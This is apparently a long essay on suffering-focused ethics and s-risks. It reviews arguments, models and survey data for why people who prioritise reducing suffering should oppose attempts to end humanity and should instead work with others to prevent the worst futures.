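An attempt that harmed many people without ending civilisation would probably only delay the spread into space. According to the FAQ, the people who eventually settled space could then have much worse values, and fiercer competition could make them less concerned with safety. Vinding likewise expects attempts to backfire by weakening stability, cooperation and compassion. A comment on the forum post *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* argues that some conditions that make extinction more likely also seem to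 make s-risks more likely.

Tomasik's defence of work against catastrophes rested on the same idea. The FAQ adds that humane values may depend on historical luck, and that the Renaissance, the Enlightenment and the gradual widening of moral concern might not happen again in a rebuilt civilisation. This is plausible, but we have only one history to judge from, and today's values could also get worse without a catastrophe.

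Almost every partial success would count as a failure. Someone who wants less suffering gains nothing from a smaller population if its descendants still settle space and treat other minds more cruelly. On the scores above, shifting one percentage point of probability from decent futures to awful ones would undo the gain from preventing nine percentage points of all futures. Whether survivors would rebuild is a separate question, but an attempt could do more harm than good even without a high chance of leading to a crueller civilisation.

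Someone who doubts that preventing extinction does any good can therefore still oppose efforts to cause it. Their doubt is a reason to spend resources on other work.

### Wild animals, new civilisations and machines

If humans disappeared and nature survived, wild animals would continue to suffer, and nobody would be left to help them. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* distinguishes this outcome from the end of all life on Earth, which could be positive for someone who thinks that life contains more bad than good and will stay that way. The end of humanity alone would be negative if only humans could relieve the suffering that remained.

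Even a small change in the human population can have this effect. In his 2021 essay, Vinding criticises the antinatalist philosopher David Benatar for counting the harm people do to animals by destroying habitats, but not the suffering of the animals that would have been born there. Fewer people could mean more wild animals, and so more suffering. Vinding does not claim to have counted every effect, and suggests that antinatalists might do more good by arguing against the breeding of wild animals.

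Wild animal suffering alone does not settle the question, though. If humans survived, they might learn to help wild animals but might also carry wildlife to other planets, as Ajantaival acknowledges. Someone who expected human colonisation to multiply suffering a billionfold would not change their mind just because wild animals would remain on Earth after humans died out.

A new civilisation would matter more. Ajantaival, drawing on Knutsson, notes that another intelligent species might evolve after humanity died out, and that beings able to suffer could evolve again even if all of today's sentient life disappeared. If the new species spread into space, it might cause more suffering than we would, or less. Hartmann's nineteenth-century objection to letting humanity die out therefore still applies to anyone who wants extinction to be final. We don't know how likely a new civilisation is, and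 the argument is weaker if intelligence rarely evolves.

The FAQ argues that an AI that ended human history would probably go on to colonise space, a possibility Hartmann could not have considered. Even if the AI cared only about making paperclips, which cannot suffer, it might run the kinds of simulations and suffering subroutines that Tomasik feared, or build sentient workers, so the end of humanity might not leave an empty future.

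For this reason, the FAQ urges negative utilitarians to help make AI safe. It says that AI under human control would very likely have at least some concern for unnecessary suffering. Tomasik, however, is almost undecided about whether human control would reduce suffering. The case against causing human extinction doesn't depend on which of them is right, because it requires only that extinction could leave something else able to spread suffering.

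### Suffering elsewhere, and decisions that nobody can reverse

Ajantaival imagines a civilisation that wants to prevent all suffering on Earth and has the technology to do so by ending life there painlessly. He doubts that it should, because a civilisation that powerful and that committed to reducing suffering could do far more good by continuing to exist and guarding against suffering elsewhere in the reachable universe. Ending life on Earth would therefore sacrifice more potential good as we became more able to do it safely.

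The argument is strongest if the civilisation would keep its values. If it might later turn cruel, its power would also be a danger, so Ajantaival requires its concern for suffering to be stable. He is describing an imagined civilisation, so we cannot infer from his conclusion whether the real one will relieve more suffering than it causes. But his conclusion does remove one apparently easy case for emptying a world, in which everything would go as planned.

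Humanity might also discover and be able to prevent sources of suffering that nobody has yet thought of, or other colonisers might take our place and do worse. Vinding thinks the uncertainty about such comparisons is itself a strong reason against trying to end civilisation. Extinction is irreversible, whereas people who survive can learn more and change course. Without that difference, uncertainty would not favour survival, since humanity could equally turn out worse than we expect.

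The FAQ gives a similar reason for caution about values. Future research on the mind could change what people believe about pleasure and pain, and even a committed negative utilitarian might be wrong. Extinction would be a much greater loss under other value systems than under negative utilitarianism, so those systems could matter even to someone who thinks they are probably wrong.

Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure of negative utilitarianism and gives the other 5 per cent to a view on which humanity's future is worth 1,000 in expectation on the earlier scale. Preventing that future gains 0.95 × 10.9, or about 10.4, and loses 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. If the future were worth only 100 on the other view, the loss would be 5, which is less than the gain. The FAQ concedes that the argument depends on how one compares values across moral theories, and there is no agreed method for that. The general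 advice against irreversible decisions is more convincing than any particular calculation.

### A simple model of an attempt

These reasons can be combined in a model that is generous to the attempt. Let S be the expected suffering if nobody makes an attempt, and let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds. Assume for now that success removes all future suffering and that failure raises expected suffering by a fraction d. After the attempt, expected suffering is

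(1 − p) × (1 + d) × S

This is greater than S whenever

p < d/(1 + d)

If d is 0.5 per cent, the attempt does more harm than good unless its chance of success is above about 0.5 per cent. Tomasik's imaginary button for preventing colonisation is certain to work (p = 1), so we can't infer anything about an attempt that might fail from his willingness to press it.

A 0.5 per cent increase in expected suffering is small. On the earlier scores it is 0.0545 units, which a failed attempt would cause by raising the probability of an awful future from 10 per cent to about 10.055 per cent. Lost cooperation could have an equally large effect. If work against s-risks was going to reduce expected suffering by 1 per cent, and a failed attempt discredited the people doing it so badly that half the benefit was lost, d would be about 0.5 per cent.

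The assumption that success removes all suffering is unrealistic. If success left a fraction r of the original suffering, because of wild animals, a later civilisation or a machine that spread through space, the threshold would rise to d/(1 + d − r).

| Increase in suffering after failure (d) | Harmful if p is below, when success removes everything | Harmful if p is below, when half remains |
|---|---|---|
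| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 28.6% |

If success would leave at least as much suffering as before, r is 1 or more and the attempt is harmful whatever its chance of success. Someone who thinks that other colonisers would replace us and do worse already accepts that r is at least 1.

All these numbers are illustrative. For small probabilities, the model reduces the question to roughly whether d is larger than p, but it gives no way to measure either. A tiny chance of success is not enough to show that d is larger, because a failed attempt that nobody noticed might also have almost no effect. Failure could even make people more careful or compassionate, in which case d would be negative and the argument from backfiring would no longer hold. There are good reasons to expect a positive d, but they are based on reasoning about human behaviour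 rather than measurements.

An attempt that passed the threshold would not necessarily be the best choice, even for someone who counted only suffering. With p at 1 per cent and d at 0.5 per cent, an attempt would reduce expected suffering by about 0.5 per cent in the model. Shifting a tenth of a percentage point of probability from awful futures to decent ones would reduce it by about 0.9 per cent, without killing anyone or making enemies.

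### The unilateralist's curse

Anyone who estimated p and d could be wrong, and the person who acted would probably be the most wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They consider cases where any member of a group can carry out a plan alone and everyone wants what is best for all. If each acts on their own judgement, whoever thinks most highly of the plan decides whether it happens. Even when the group's estimates are right on average, the highest will tend to be too high.

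Their name for this comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated the prize's value. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced them but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed huge areas of farmland.

In the model, each person's estimate is the plan's true value plus a random error. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, so the plan is harmful by about the size of a typical error. A single judge then has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that ten independent judges all reject it is 0.84^10, or about 18 per cent, so at least one will favour it about 82 per cent of the time. This chance is about 50 per cent with four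 judges and about 97 per cent with twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The judges can share their information, though they may still disagree. They can also set a threshold above zero for acting. If the values of possible plans vary as much as the errors in the judges' estimates, each of two judges should act only when their own estimate is more than about half a standard deviation above zero, and each of four only when it is more than one standard deviation above. Or the judges can follow the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought" and leave the decision to the group.

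A majority vote would work much better than acting alone. In the example, the ten judges would approve the harmful plan only if at least six of them made the same mistake, which would happen about once in 500 votes. Someone who cannot hold a vote can consider how others would vote. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss whether everyone affected by a plan should have a say, not just those able to carry it out. A plan to empty the future would affect everyone, and hardly anyone would vote for it.

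Applying this to emptying the future has two weaknesses. First, the 82 per cent figure assumes that the plan is harmful, so it cannot be evidence of harm. Second, the errors may not be independent. Ten people who had read the same few essays might make the same mistake. If their errors were identical, the figure would fall back to 16 per cent, and their agreement would be worth little as evidence.

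The model also assumes that everyone has the same idea of the common good, as one commenter on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* observes. A strict negative utilitarian could dismiss most people's opposition as a disagreement about values. Opposition from other people who put suffering first would be harder to dismiss, because they share the goal, have thought about the same question, and have concluded that an attempt would make things worse.

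The post itself raises the objection that acting alone has usually done good, citing people such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have improved history, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues would presumably have disapproved. They suggest that people in the past may have been too obedient for other reasons, so that the curse partly corrected a different bias. We may also remember successful rebels better than harmful ones. Schindler and Tubman rescued people from violence, so their example hardly supports someone who wants to decide for all of humanity that it should have no future.

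Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often deal with the curse. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug should usually pass it on for development, because many later tests exist to catch the dangers. The curse matters most for rare disasters, new technologies and areas with little regulation, where society has no such safeguards. If an attempt to empty the future were a mistake, nobody could correct it later.

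The curse also applies to people who want to settle space. If any of several groups could begin an irreversible expansion, the most optimistic one might do so even if most of them thought it harmful. Applied fairly, the argument is therefore a reason for both sides to seek agreement. It does not justify opponents of colonisation using force to prevent it, because Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to one person who blocks something that everyone else wants. They mention the giantess in Norse mythology who kept the god Baldr in the underworld because she alone refused to weep for him.

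### Non-violence as a fixed rule

Ajantaival recommends that people who want to minimise suffering treat non-violence as "pragmatically absolute". He justifies the rule by its consequences, but says they should follow it without looking for exceptions. He thinks that minimising suffering is too abstract to guide everyday action, and that people who believe they have found an exception have usually deceived themselves. If respect for other sentient beings broke down, the worst futures would also become more likely. He notes that non-violent political movements have often been more successful than violent ones, although that evidence comes from campaigns with far more ordinary goals.

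Vinding proposes a similar rule against attempts to destroy the world, even for people whose only aim is to reduce suffering. The rule is not strict pacifism, since people may still defend themselves against attackers. He admits that on any plausible consequentialist view, including classical utilitarianism, there is some probability that ending sentient life would be best. A rule that depends entirely on consequences could therefore, in principle, be revised.

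It can still hold if one person's estimates change. Suppose, for illustration, that violence would reduce suffering in one of every 1,000 cases where someone considers it, and that people always recognise that case but also wrongly approve of violence in 5 per cent of the others. There would be about 50 mistaken approvals for every correct one, so a person who felt sure of having found an exception would be right about 2 per cent of the time. A very large gain in the rare correct case might still outweigh many failures, but the person claiming such a gain would be relying on the same unreliable judgement.

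The rule is also useful because other people can rely on it. If a group promised to avoid violence only while its calculations favoured peace, it would lose other people's trust even if the result never changed, because they would have to worry that it might. A fixed rule can earn that trust, so a negative utilitarian has reason to keep it even when a new estimate seems to favour breaking it.

This defence would give a strict negative utilitarian no other reason to keep the rule if strong public evidence showed that violence reliably reduced suffering and did little damage to trust. But we may have no idea which actions improve the distant future. The estimates of p and d would then be worthless, and so would any calculation in favour of an attempt. Vinding argues in *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* that we could still try to reduce suffering by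 acting on virtues, even if no view based on consequences gave us guidance.

People with other suffering-focused views do not need the estimates to oppose ending sentient life. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld, whom Vinding quotes, holds that no amount of bliss justifies allowing one being to suffer torture for life, but is sure that seeking to destroy sentient life is wrong even if it could be painless. The philosopher Clark Wolf suggests that a duty not to kill could override the duty to relieve suffering. Daniel Breyer, a scholar of Buddhism, compares someone who would end suffering by destroying the world to a cancer doctor who would end the disease by killing the patient. On views like these, ending sentient life would be wrong even if success were certain and painless, so other people have less reason to fear what those who hold them might do if the estimates changed.

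## 2016 to 2018: preventing the worst futures as a shared aim

In their 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor proposed making the worst futures less likely as an aim that people with different values could share. They argued that we can pursue it whether or not humanity ought to have a long future. It also gives people who put suffering first, but refuse to try to bring about a future without life, something to work on.

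They compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, where each ticket is a way the future could go. A tiny share lead to a utopia that almost everyone would welcome. Other good tickets bring vast happiness along with some serious suffering, and the bad ones bring suffering on an unprecedented scale. Work that only keeps humanity alive buys more tickets without changing the mix, so the more weight people give to suffering, the fewer tickets they will want. Reducing s-risks removes bad tickets, which people can support whether they want many tickets or few.

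Real projects rarely affect only the chance of survival or only the quality of the future. Althaus and Gloor think that a more stable world would plausibly improve both, and that some work on AI safety reduces the risks of both extinction and vast suffering.

### Why bad tickets may be common and overlooked

Like Baumann, Althaus and Gloor argue that vast suffering could come about in many separate ways. A powerful AI with no concern for suffering would have no reason to avoid causing it, and would need to find only one way of advancing its goals that hurt huge numbers of minds. They see weak support for this in evolution, which is also indifferent to suffering and has produced a great deal of it in nature. They add that people misjudge risks of this form, citing research by the psychologists Bar-Hillel and Neter. Most participants judged it less likely that at least one of several events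 would happen than that a particular one of them would, which cannot be true.

Althaus and Gloor also give reasons why so few people work on the problem. We tend to overrate the chance of things we want, and thinking about enormous suffering every day is depressing. Preventing extinction also appeals to our wish to protect ourselves and our families, while the victims of an s-risk might be small or unfamiliar minds in the distant future. They conclude that nobody has yet taken the easiest opportunities. But this assumes that easy opportunities exist, and other people may have stayed away because they judged the risks too unlikely or too hard to influence.

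To argue that the risks can be influenced, they compare utopia to a bull's-eye. Creating vast happiness without vast suffering requires many things to go right, so it takes great control over the future. Avoiding the worst outcomes could take less control, because many other outcomes would be acceptable.

This is in some tension with the argument from many routes. With Baumann's twenty independent risks, removing one only lowers the chance that at least one occurs from 18.2 to 17.4 per cent. If a utopia needs ten independent things to go right, each with a probability of 80 per cent, raising one of those probabilities to 90 per cent increases the chance of utopia from 10.7 to 12.1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that promoting a specific outcome like utopia isn't always harder than avoiding many dangers. Avoiding the worst futures looks easier if the dangers have common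 causes, because one measure can then reduce several at once.

### A wider audience

The idea reached more people through a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston. The talk, *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), began with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. A technician wants a copy of a woman's mind, running on a small computer, to manage her household. When the copy refuses, he speeds up time for her, and she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. The story has only one victim, so it is not an s-risk, but it shows how somebody who only wants obedience can cause terrible suffering without enjoying it.

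Daniel classified risks by how many individuals an event would affect and how bad it would be for each. A fatal car crash is terrible for a few people, while lifelong torture would be worse for its victim. S-risks, by the definition he used, are extreme on both measures. He therefore called them the worst existential risks in his title, but he warned against concluding that preventing them must be the top priority. That also depends on how likely they are, whether we can do anything about them and how many people are already trying.

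Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less probable than human extinction caused by AI, because they require only technology that people worried about extinction were already discussing. The first software able to suffer might be unable to tell us about it, and we could create it in large numbers without noticing its suffering. A conflict between rival powers might also cause great suffering that none of them wanted. He thought anyone who feared extinction from AI but dismissed s-risks should explain why.

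One possible explanation is that the scenarios with suffering software also require software that can suffer, and something that creates enough of it. If there were a 10 per cent chance of losing control of AI, a 50 per cent chance that software can suffer and a 20 per cent chance that such an AI would create suffering software on a vast scale, the chance of all three would be 1 per cent, a tenth of the chance of losing control. Daniel pointed out that most current theories of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle, but this addresses only the first of these extra conditions. His comparison is reasonable as a claim that both risks deserve attention, but weaker as a claim that they are about equally likely.

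He also separated the two kinds of work more sharply than the lottery image does. Having every advanced AI shut itself down after a thousand years would hardly reduce extinction risk, but it would prevent suffering from lasting longer than that. Disaster shelters and protection against pandemics could help humanity survive, but to a first approximation they would not change how the survivors' future went.

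At the end of the talk, Daniel compared everyone who cares about the distant future to passengers sharing a car on a long journey. Some mainly want to avoid a storm in one direction, and others mainly want to reach a summer's day in another. Since nobody can see far ahead, he suggested that they compare maps and settle their disagreements without crashing the car.

### Gloor's comparison of two futures

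In 2018, Gloor tried to work out what people who prioritise preventing bad things should do about the distant future. He asked them to imagine a 10 per cent chance that life continues for ever much as it is now, with all suffering confined to Earth, and another 10 per cent chance that civilisation spreads through space. In this second future, 90 per cent of an astronomical population suffer moderately, the rest suffer severely or unbearably, and there is little or no happiness.

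Suppose one project would turn every future of the first kind into a paradise without suffering, while another would shift a single percentage point of probability from the second future to the first. Let the suffering in the first future be 1 unit, and in the second a million units:

- Creating paradise prevents 0.10 × 1 = 0.1 units of expected suffering.
- Making the terrible future slightly less likely prevents 0.01 × 999,999, or about 10,000 units.

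The second project does about 100,000 times as much to reduce suffering. It would still do more if the terrible future contained only twelve times as much suffering as the first, because the two projects are equal at eleven times. The comparison therefore doesn't require an exact forecast of how bad things could get, though it assumes that a one-point shift is possible. Gloor did not offer 10 per cent as a forecast. He thought futures this bad were very rare, and he expected most futures with vast suffering to contain some happiness too, perhaps a great deal.

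That mixture makes cooperation difficult. Gloor compared how different value systems would rank several futures, including a paradise spread over many galaxies in which 1 per cent of lives are constant misery. The scores below are illustrative. The middle column gives the scores of someone who values new happy lives but gives much more weight to misery, and the last column those of someone who counts only suffering.

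| Future | Upside-focused | Downside-focused | Suffering only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | −100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Things stay as they are | 0 | 0 | about 0 |
| Paradise on Earth | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paradise across galaxies, with 1 per cent in misery | 989 | −0.1 | −10 |
| Paradise across galaxies | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |

The upside-focused person sees the greatest difference between a small paradise and a vast one, while the other two see it between astronomical suffering and everything else. Yet all three would gain 10 or 11 points if someone relieved the misery in the flawed paradise. If someone instead prevented that misery by keeping civilisation on Earth, with conditions unchanged, the upside-focused person would lose 989 points, the second would gain only 0.1, and only the third would gain as much as before.

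Gloor's condition for a shared aim follows from this difference. People with almost any values would welcome a way of preventing suffering that leaves the happiness around it intact, but few would welcome one that removes the happiness too. For example, if some simulated minds suffered, people with very different values could support rules against creating the kinds that suffer. A ban on all simulated minds would prevent the same suffering but would antagonise anyone who hoped for billions of happy ones. "Preventing s-risks" can describe either policy, so people who agree on that aim may still disagree about what to do.

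### A parliament of moral views

For people who doubt that suffering deserves special priority but are not certain, Althaus and Gloor suggest imagining a moral parliament. Each moral view has delegates in proportion to how plausible the person finds it, and the delegates bargain and vote on what to do.

Someone who thinks suffering-focused views are 20 per cent likely to be right would give them 20 of 100 seats. Those delegates care about s-risks far more than about most other questions, so they could vote with the majority on those questions in exchange for some spending on s-risks. The majority would have little reason to refuse, because its members also want to prevent vast suffering. The minority could therefore have more influence over s-risk spending than its 20 seats alone would give it.

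Multiplying each view's stakes by its probability would make securing the vast paradise in the table above very important, even if the upside-focused view had only a 5 per cent chance of being right. Gloor gave this method some weight but preferred the parliament, because multiplying so predictably favours views on which large happy populations have enormous value.

The parliament does not settle disputes about how probable each view is. Someone who gives suffering-focused views a probability of 1 per cent would allow them one delegate in a hundred. The parliament also applies in both directions, as Althaus and Gloor acknowledge. Someone who cares mainly about suffering but has doubts should give some seats to delegates who want humanity to survive.

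People also disagree less about what is bad than about what is good. Some think only happiness has value, while others add friendship, justice, knowledge or contact with reality, and might see little worth in a galaxy of contented minds living in illusions. Hardly anyone denies that agony is bad, whether or not the victim has true beliefs about the world. Someone unsure which goods matter might therefore feel safer preventing agony than creating any particular kind of bliss. But they could accept this argument and still expect so much happiness that preventing extinction came first, because the argument concerns how good or bad different lives would be, not how many there will be.

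Gloor also proposed a collective version of the parliament, in which people would support projects in proportion to how many of them would probably hold each view after long reflection. Nobody would then gain by pushing their own values at other people's expense. But people would have to predict where everyone's reflection would lead, which may be as hard to agree on as the moral question.

### If happiness is vastly greater

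The optimists who put the expected ratio of happiness to suffering at 1,000,000 to 1 argue that almost everyone wants more happiness and less suffering, very few people are sadists, and technology has already made many lives better. If people keep gaining power over their surroundings, these optimists expect them to use it to make life good.

Althaus and Gloor reply that good intentions do not guarantee good results. Technology has so far made things worse for the animals in factory farms. They also argue that such an extreme ratio leaves too little room for error.

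Suppose an optimist is 99 per cent sure of a model in which the ratio is 1,000,000 to 1. In the remaining 1 per cent of cases, the model is wrong and a future of the same size contains equal amounts of happiness and suffering. If we set the total at one unit:

- Expected happiness: about 0.99 + 0.005 = 0.995
- Expected suffering: about 0.000001 + 0.005 = 0.005001

The ratio falls to about 200 to 1. If the optimist is 99.9 per cent sure of the model, it is about 2,000 to 1, and it stays close to a million to 1 only if the optimist is almost certain. The ratio could be higher if good futures tend to be much larger than mixed ones, but a million to 1 would still require great confidence about the future.

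At 200 to 1, though, a classical utilitarian could agree that s-risks are worth preventing and still spend almost everything on humanity's survival, because removing all the suffering would improve the expected value of the future by only about half a per cent. If humanity had an 80 per cent chance of surviving, raising that chance by 0.4 percentage points would do as much good. Daniel observed that all plausible value systems consider suffering undesirable, other things being equal, but people with limited money still have to choose between reducing suffering and their other goals.

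Critics also use the lottery image to argue the opposite. If someone drew a life at random from 10^35 wonderful lives and 10^18 lives of torture, the chance of torture would be one in 10^17, far smaller than the risks people accept to visit friends. Most of us would surely take the draw, so, the critics argue, we should not treat a future with the same proportions as a disaster.

A defender of suffering-focused views can answer that a person who takes a risk with their own life consents to it, whereas in the actual future some people would enjoy the wonderful lives and others would suffer the torture, without having chosen for themselves. This is a good objection to treating all of humanity as a single gambler. But it doesn't help someone who thinks benefits to some can never outweigh harms to others, yet accepts ordinary activities, such as driving for pleasure, that are sure to injure somebody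 eventually.

### Is concern for suffering a minority view?

The other common complaint is that hardly anyone gives suffering so much weight. One trade in the debate was a week of torture for forty years of happiness, a ratio of about 1:2,000 by duration. Critics said they would accept it, and that most people, including some who have survived years of torture, are glad to be alive despite the pain in their lives.

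Gloor doubted that being glad to live shows that happiness has outweighed suffering. People also live for their families, projects and ideals, and evolution would hardly favour animals that readily judged their lives not worth living. An engineer could design a being that felt only agony but always wanted to go on living. Gloor thought we should respect its wish to live without calling its existence good. This is a fair caution, but it makes the disagreement hard to settle, because few people's testimony about their own lives could then count against a suffering-focused view.

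*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants in total. Three of the experiments described a world of happy and unhappy people and asked what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed. In the first of these, participants imagined happiness like falling in love and unhappiness like torture. The second used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with mild feelings at −1 and +1. In the third, the researchers told participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity.

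| Experiment and participants | Happiness and suffering described | Happy people required |
|---|---|---|
| First (474) | Both extreme | 76% |
| Second (356) | Both extreme | 72% |
| | Mild happiness, extreme suffering | 82% |
| | Extreme happiness, mild suffering | 62% |
| | Both mild | 65% |
| Third (278) | Both mild and equally intense | 62% |

On average, people gave more weight to suffering. The first experiment's result implies about three happy people for each unhappy one, and the third's about 1.6. Half the participants in these two experiments instead considered the share of happy time within a life, and gave almost the same answers. The third experiment matters most because its participants had accepted that an hour of the happiness followed by an hour of the suffering would feel neutral overall. But 37 per cent of them required only 50 or 51 per cent happiness, as a classical utilitarian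 would, and 51 was the most common answer.

These ratios are far too low to settle the debate. Gloor estimated that a view becomes clearly downside-focused when it gives reducing extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as much weight as creating the best happiness. An average ratio of three to one would make someone a little less optimistic about the future but wouldn't change what they should work on.

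But the answers do not really measure exchange rates, because participants responded to intensity much less than the second experiment's scale implied. If we took that scale literally and weighed happiness and suffering equally, about 99 per cent of people would have to be mildly happy to outweigh the rest in extreme suffering, but participants asked for only 82 per cent. With extreme happiness and mild suffering, about 1 per cent would have to be happy, but participants asked for 62 per cent.

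The wording of the question also greatly affects people's answers. In an early trial by the same team, 172 people considered pushing a button to create a new world, and they typically answered that it would need about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. In another trial, the median answer was 8.5 when people were asked how many times more happy people there should be, compared with 3 or 4 for the usual wording.

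### Adding people to the world

In two further experiments, Caviola and colleagues asked participants how much better or worse a world would become with one more person in it. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). In the first experiment, with 157 participants, adding an extremely happy person to a million people with neutral lives scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, about equally far from 4. The second experiment, with 369 participants, found the same balance whether the world began empty or already held 10 billion people.

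The philosopher William MacAskill has cited this result as evidence that people think creating happy lives is roughly as good as creating unhappy ones is bad. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* replies that the result came from one question, while other parts of the research found that people give more weight to suffering. Stijn Bruers, who reviewed the research in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, reported only "weak confidence" in the balanced result and expected the answers to depend on the choices offered. An early trial supports his doubt. In it, 101 people rated pushing a button on a magical machine that would create one person. Creating a happy person scored 4.4, slightly better than neutral, while creating an unhappy one scored 1.4, close to the lowest possible mark.

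Another experiment is more directly relevant to the distant future. Caviola and colleagues described pairs of civilisations to 789 participants. Both civilisations would last for millions of years with no shortage of planets or resources, but one was ten times as large as the other. Participants rated which should exist on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger).

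| Population sizes | Everyone happy | Everyone unhappy | Everyone neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 | 4.65 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 | 3.98 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 | 3.48 |

People wanted more happy people only up to a point, preferring one billion to ten billion, but their wish for fewer unhappy people grew stronger as the numbers rose. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* treats these preferences as evidence that a representative government would put preventing vast misery ahead of creating a vast happy population. The essay also cites Tomasik's survey of 99 people, about 45 per cent of whom said that no number of extra happy years would persuade them to accept one minute of extreme suffering.

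A dislike of crowding may explain part of the pattern. Participants judged larger populations less favourably even when their members were neither happy nor unhappy, and several mentioned overcrowding in their comments although the researchers had ruled it out. But this explains only part of the pattern, because the difference between happy and unhappy populations remained after the researchers adjusted for the general preference for smaller populations. No question involved more than 10 billion people, so the Center for Reducing Suffering is guessing when it extends the result to whole galaxies.

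*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the extra weight on suffering to the World Happiness Report, which collects people's ratings of their own lives, and the total for the world becomes negative. But the weight can change from about 3 to 100 when the question is worded differently, so the negative total may reflect the wording more than the state of the world.

Even a stable majority opinion could be mistaken. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal loses much more by dying than it gains from a single mating. Engineered minds might not have this imbalance, which is one argument for discounting our intuitions. In *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection*, the Center for Reducing Suffering asks why we should assume that happiness can morally outweigh suffering, even when the two are equally intense. Stronger pleasures would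 not settle that question, so the argument from evolution can only persuade people who already accept that some amount of happiness can outweigh suffering.

In the surveys, many people give suffering extra weight, and in some polls a substantial minority refuse any trade between suffering and happiness, so concern for suffering is not eccentric. The surveys provide much less support for the claim that most people, thinking clearly, would put s-risks ahead of everything else.

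### Intermediate goals

People who disagree about how much s-risks matter might still agree on steps to reduce them. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, recommends working towards intermediate goals that many value systems can support for their own reasons. He returns to the lottery analogy and points out that reducing s-risks makes the tickets we already hold more valuable, whether or not we want more of them.

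His suggestions include widening moral concern to all beings who can suffer, setting cooperative norms for new technologies, keeping sadistic or vengeful people away from great power, and steering societies away from fanaticism and escalating conflict. He also suggests correcting incentives to ignore harm and improving how institutions form beliefs. Someone worried about present-day cruelty or the survival of civilisation could support most of these measures without having heard of s-risks.

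Ajantaival thinks such goals would also be easier to pursue. "Reduce s-risks" is abstract and endless, and someone who succeeds may see no visible result. People stay motivated more easily when they can build something, see progress and finish a task. A positive goal, such as strengthening cooperation, may therefore hold their attention better than a list of dangers, and they can measure their progress towards it.

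The approach could also help with the problem of many separate routes to disaster. If fanaticism makes several of them more likely, reducing it lowers all those risks. Ajantaival expects dangerous conditions to be much worse in combination than separately, and advises keeping all of them fairly low rather than trying to eliminate one. Whether that is the best plan depends on how the conditions combine. If a catastrophe required all of them, eliminating any one would be enough to prevent it.

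One more person may add little to a goal that already has wide support. Althaus and Gloor argued that s-risks deserve attention partly because so few people work on them, but a great many people already work for peace and better institutions. Narrower work, such as making AI systems less likely to cause extreme harm in a conflict, has fewer natural supporters, so more of it may remain to be done. Ajantaival puts this narrower work in a separate list for people focused on s-risks.

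He also warns that progress towards an intermediate goal does not necessarily reduce suffering, and that people can become so attached to a measure that they forget its purpose. More cooperation, for example, would not help the victims of a society that cooperated in exploiting them. Ajantaival admits there is no consensus on which goals are most promising, and that our actions could affect the distant future in ways we cannot predict. He therefore advises people to compare strategies and avoid acting too early, since a mistake could make s-risks worse.

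## 2018 to 2021: whether preventing extinction reduces or increases s-risk

People who disagree about suffering can agree to prevent the worst futures, but many of them work mainly to keep humanity alive. That work may seem harmful to people who prioritize reducing suffering.

### Would civilisation recover?

Gloor argued in 2018 that human extinction would make space colonisation much less likely, and so remove most of the s-risks that people might cause. Vast suffering might still exist elsewhere, with nobody left to relieve it, but he thought this unlikely because the universe appears to be empty. On these grounds alone, preventing extinction looks bad from a downside-focused point of view. But most disasters would leave survivors, so Gloor also considered how likely they were to rebuild, and whether their civilisation would be worse than ours.

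After talking to researchers who had studied recovery, he put the probability that a catastrophe from biotechnology or nuclear war would merely delay space colonisation at about 80 to 93 per cent. He expected this to surprise people, because the end of civilisation would be about equally terrible for those of us alive today whether a few people survived or none did, so we seldom think about what the survivors would do next. They could repopulate the Earth, and a shortage of fossil fuels would probably slow them rather than stop them. Unless the delay lasted millions of years, it would hardly affect how much of space they could eventually settle.

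Gloor concluded that preventing all catastrophes of these kinds would make space colonisation 10 to 20 per cent more likely. That is true only if a catastrophe would otherwise be certain. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent, preventing it raises the probability of colonisation by only one or two percentage points.

Whether prevention increases or reduces suffering does not depend on how likely the catastrophe is. Let q be the probability that survivors would rebuild and colonise space, and let w be the fraction by which they would cause more suffering than we would. If colonisation by our own civilisation is certain without a catastrophe and would produce 1 unit of suffering, a catastrophe leaves an expected q × (1 + w) units. Leaving aside suffering on Earth, preventing the catastrophe therefore reduces expected suffering if

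w > (1 − q)/q

| Probability of recovery (q) | How much worse a rebuilt civilisation must be (w) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 93% | 7.5% |
| 97.6% (Tomasik's 40 survivable wars to one permanent halt) | 2.5% |

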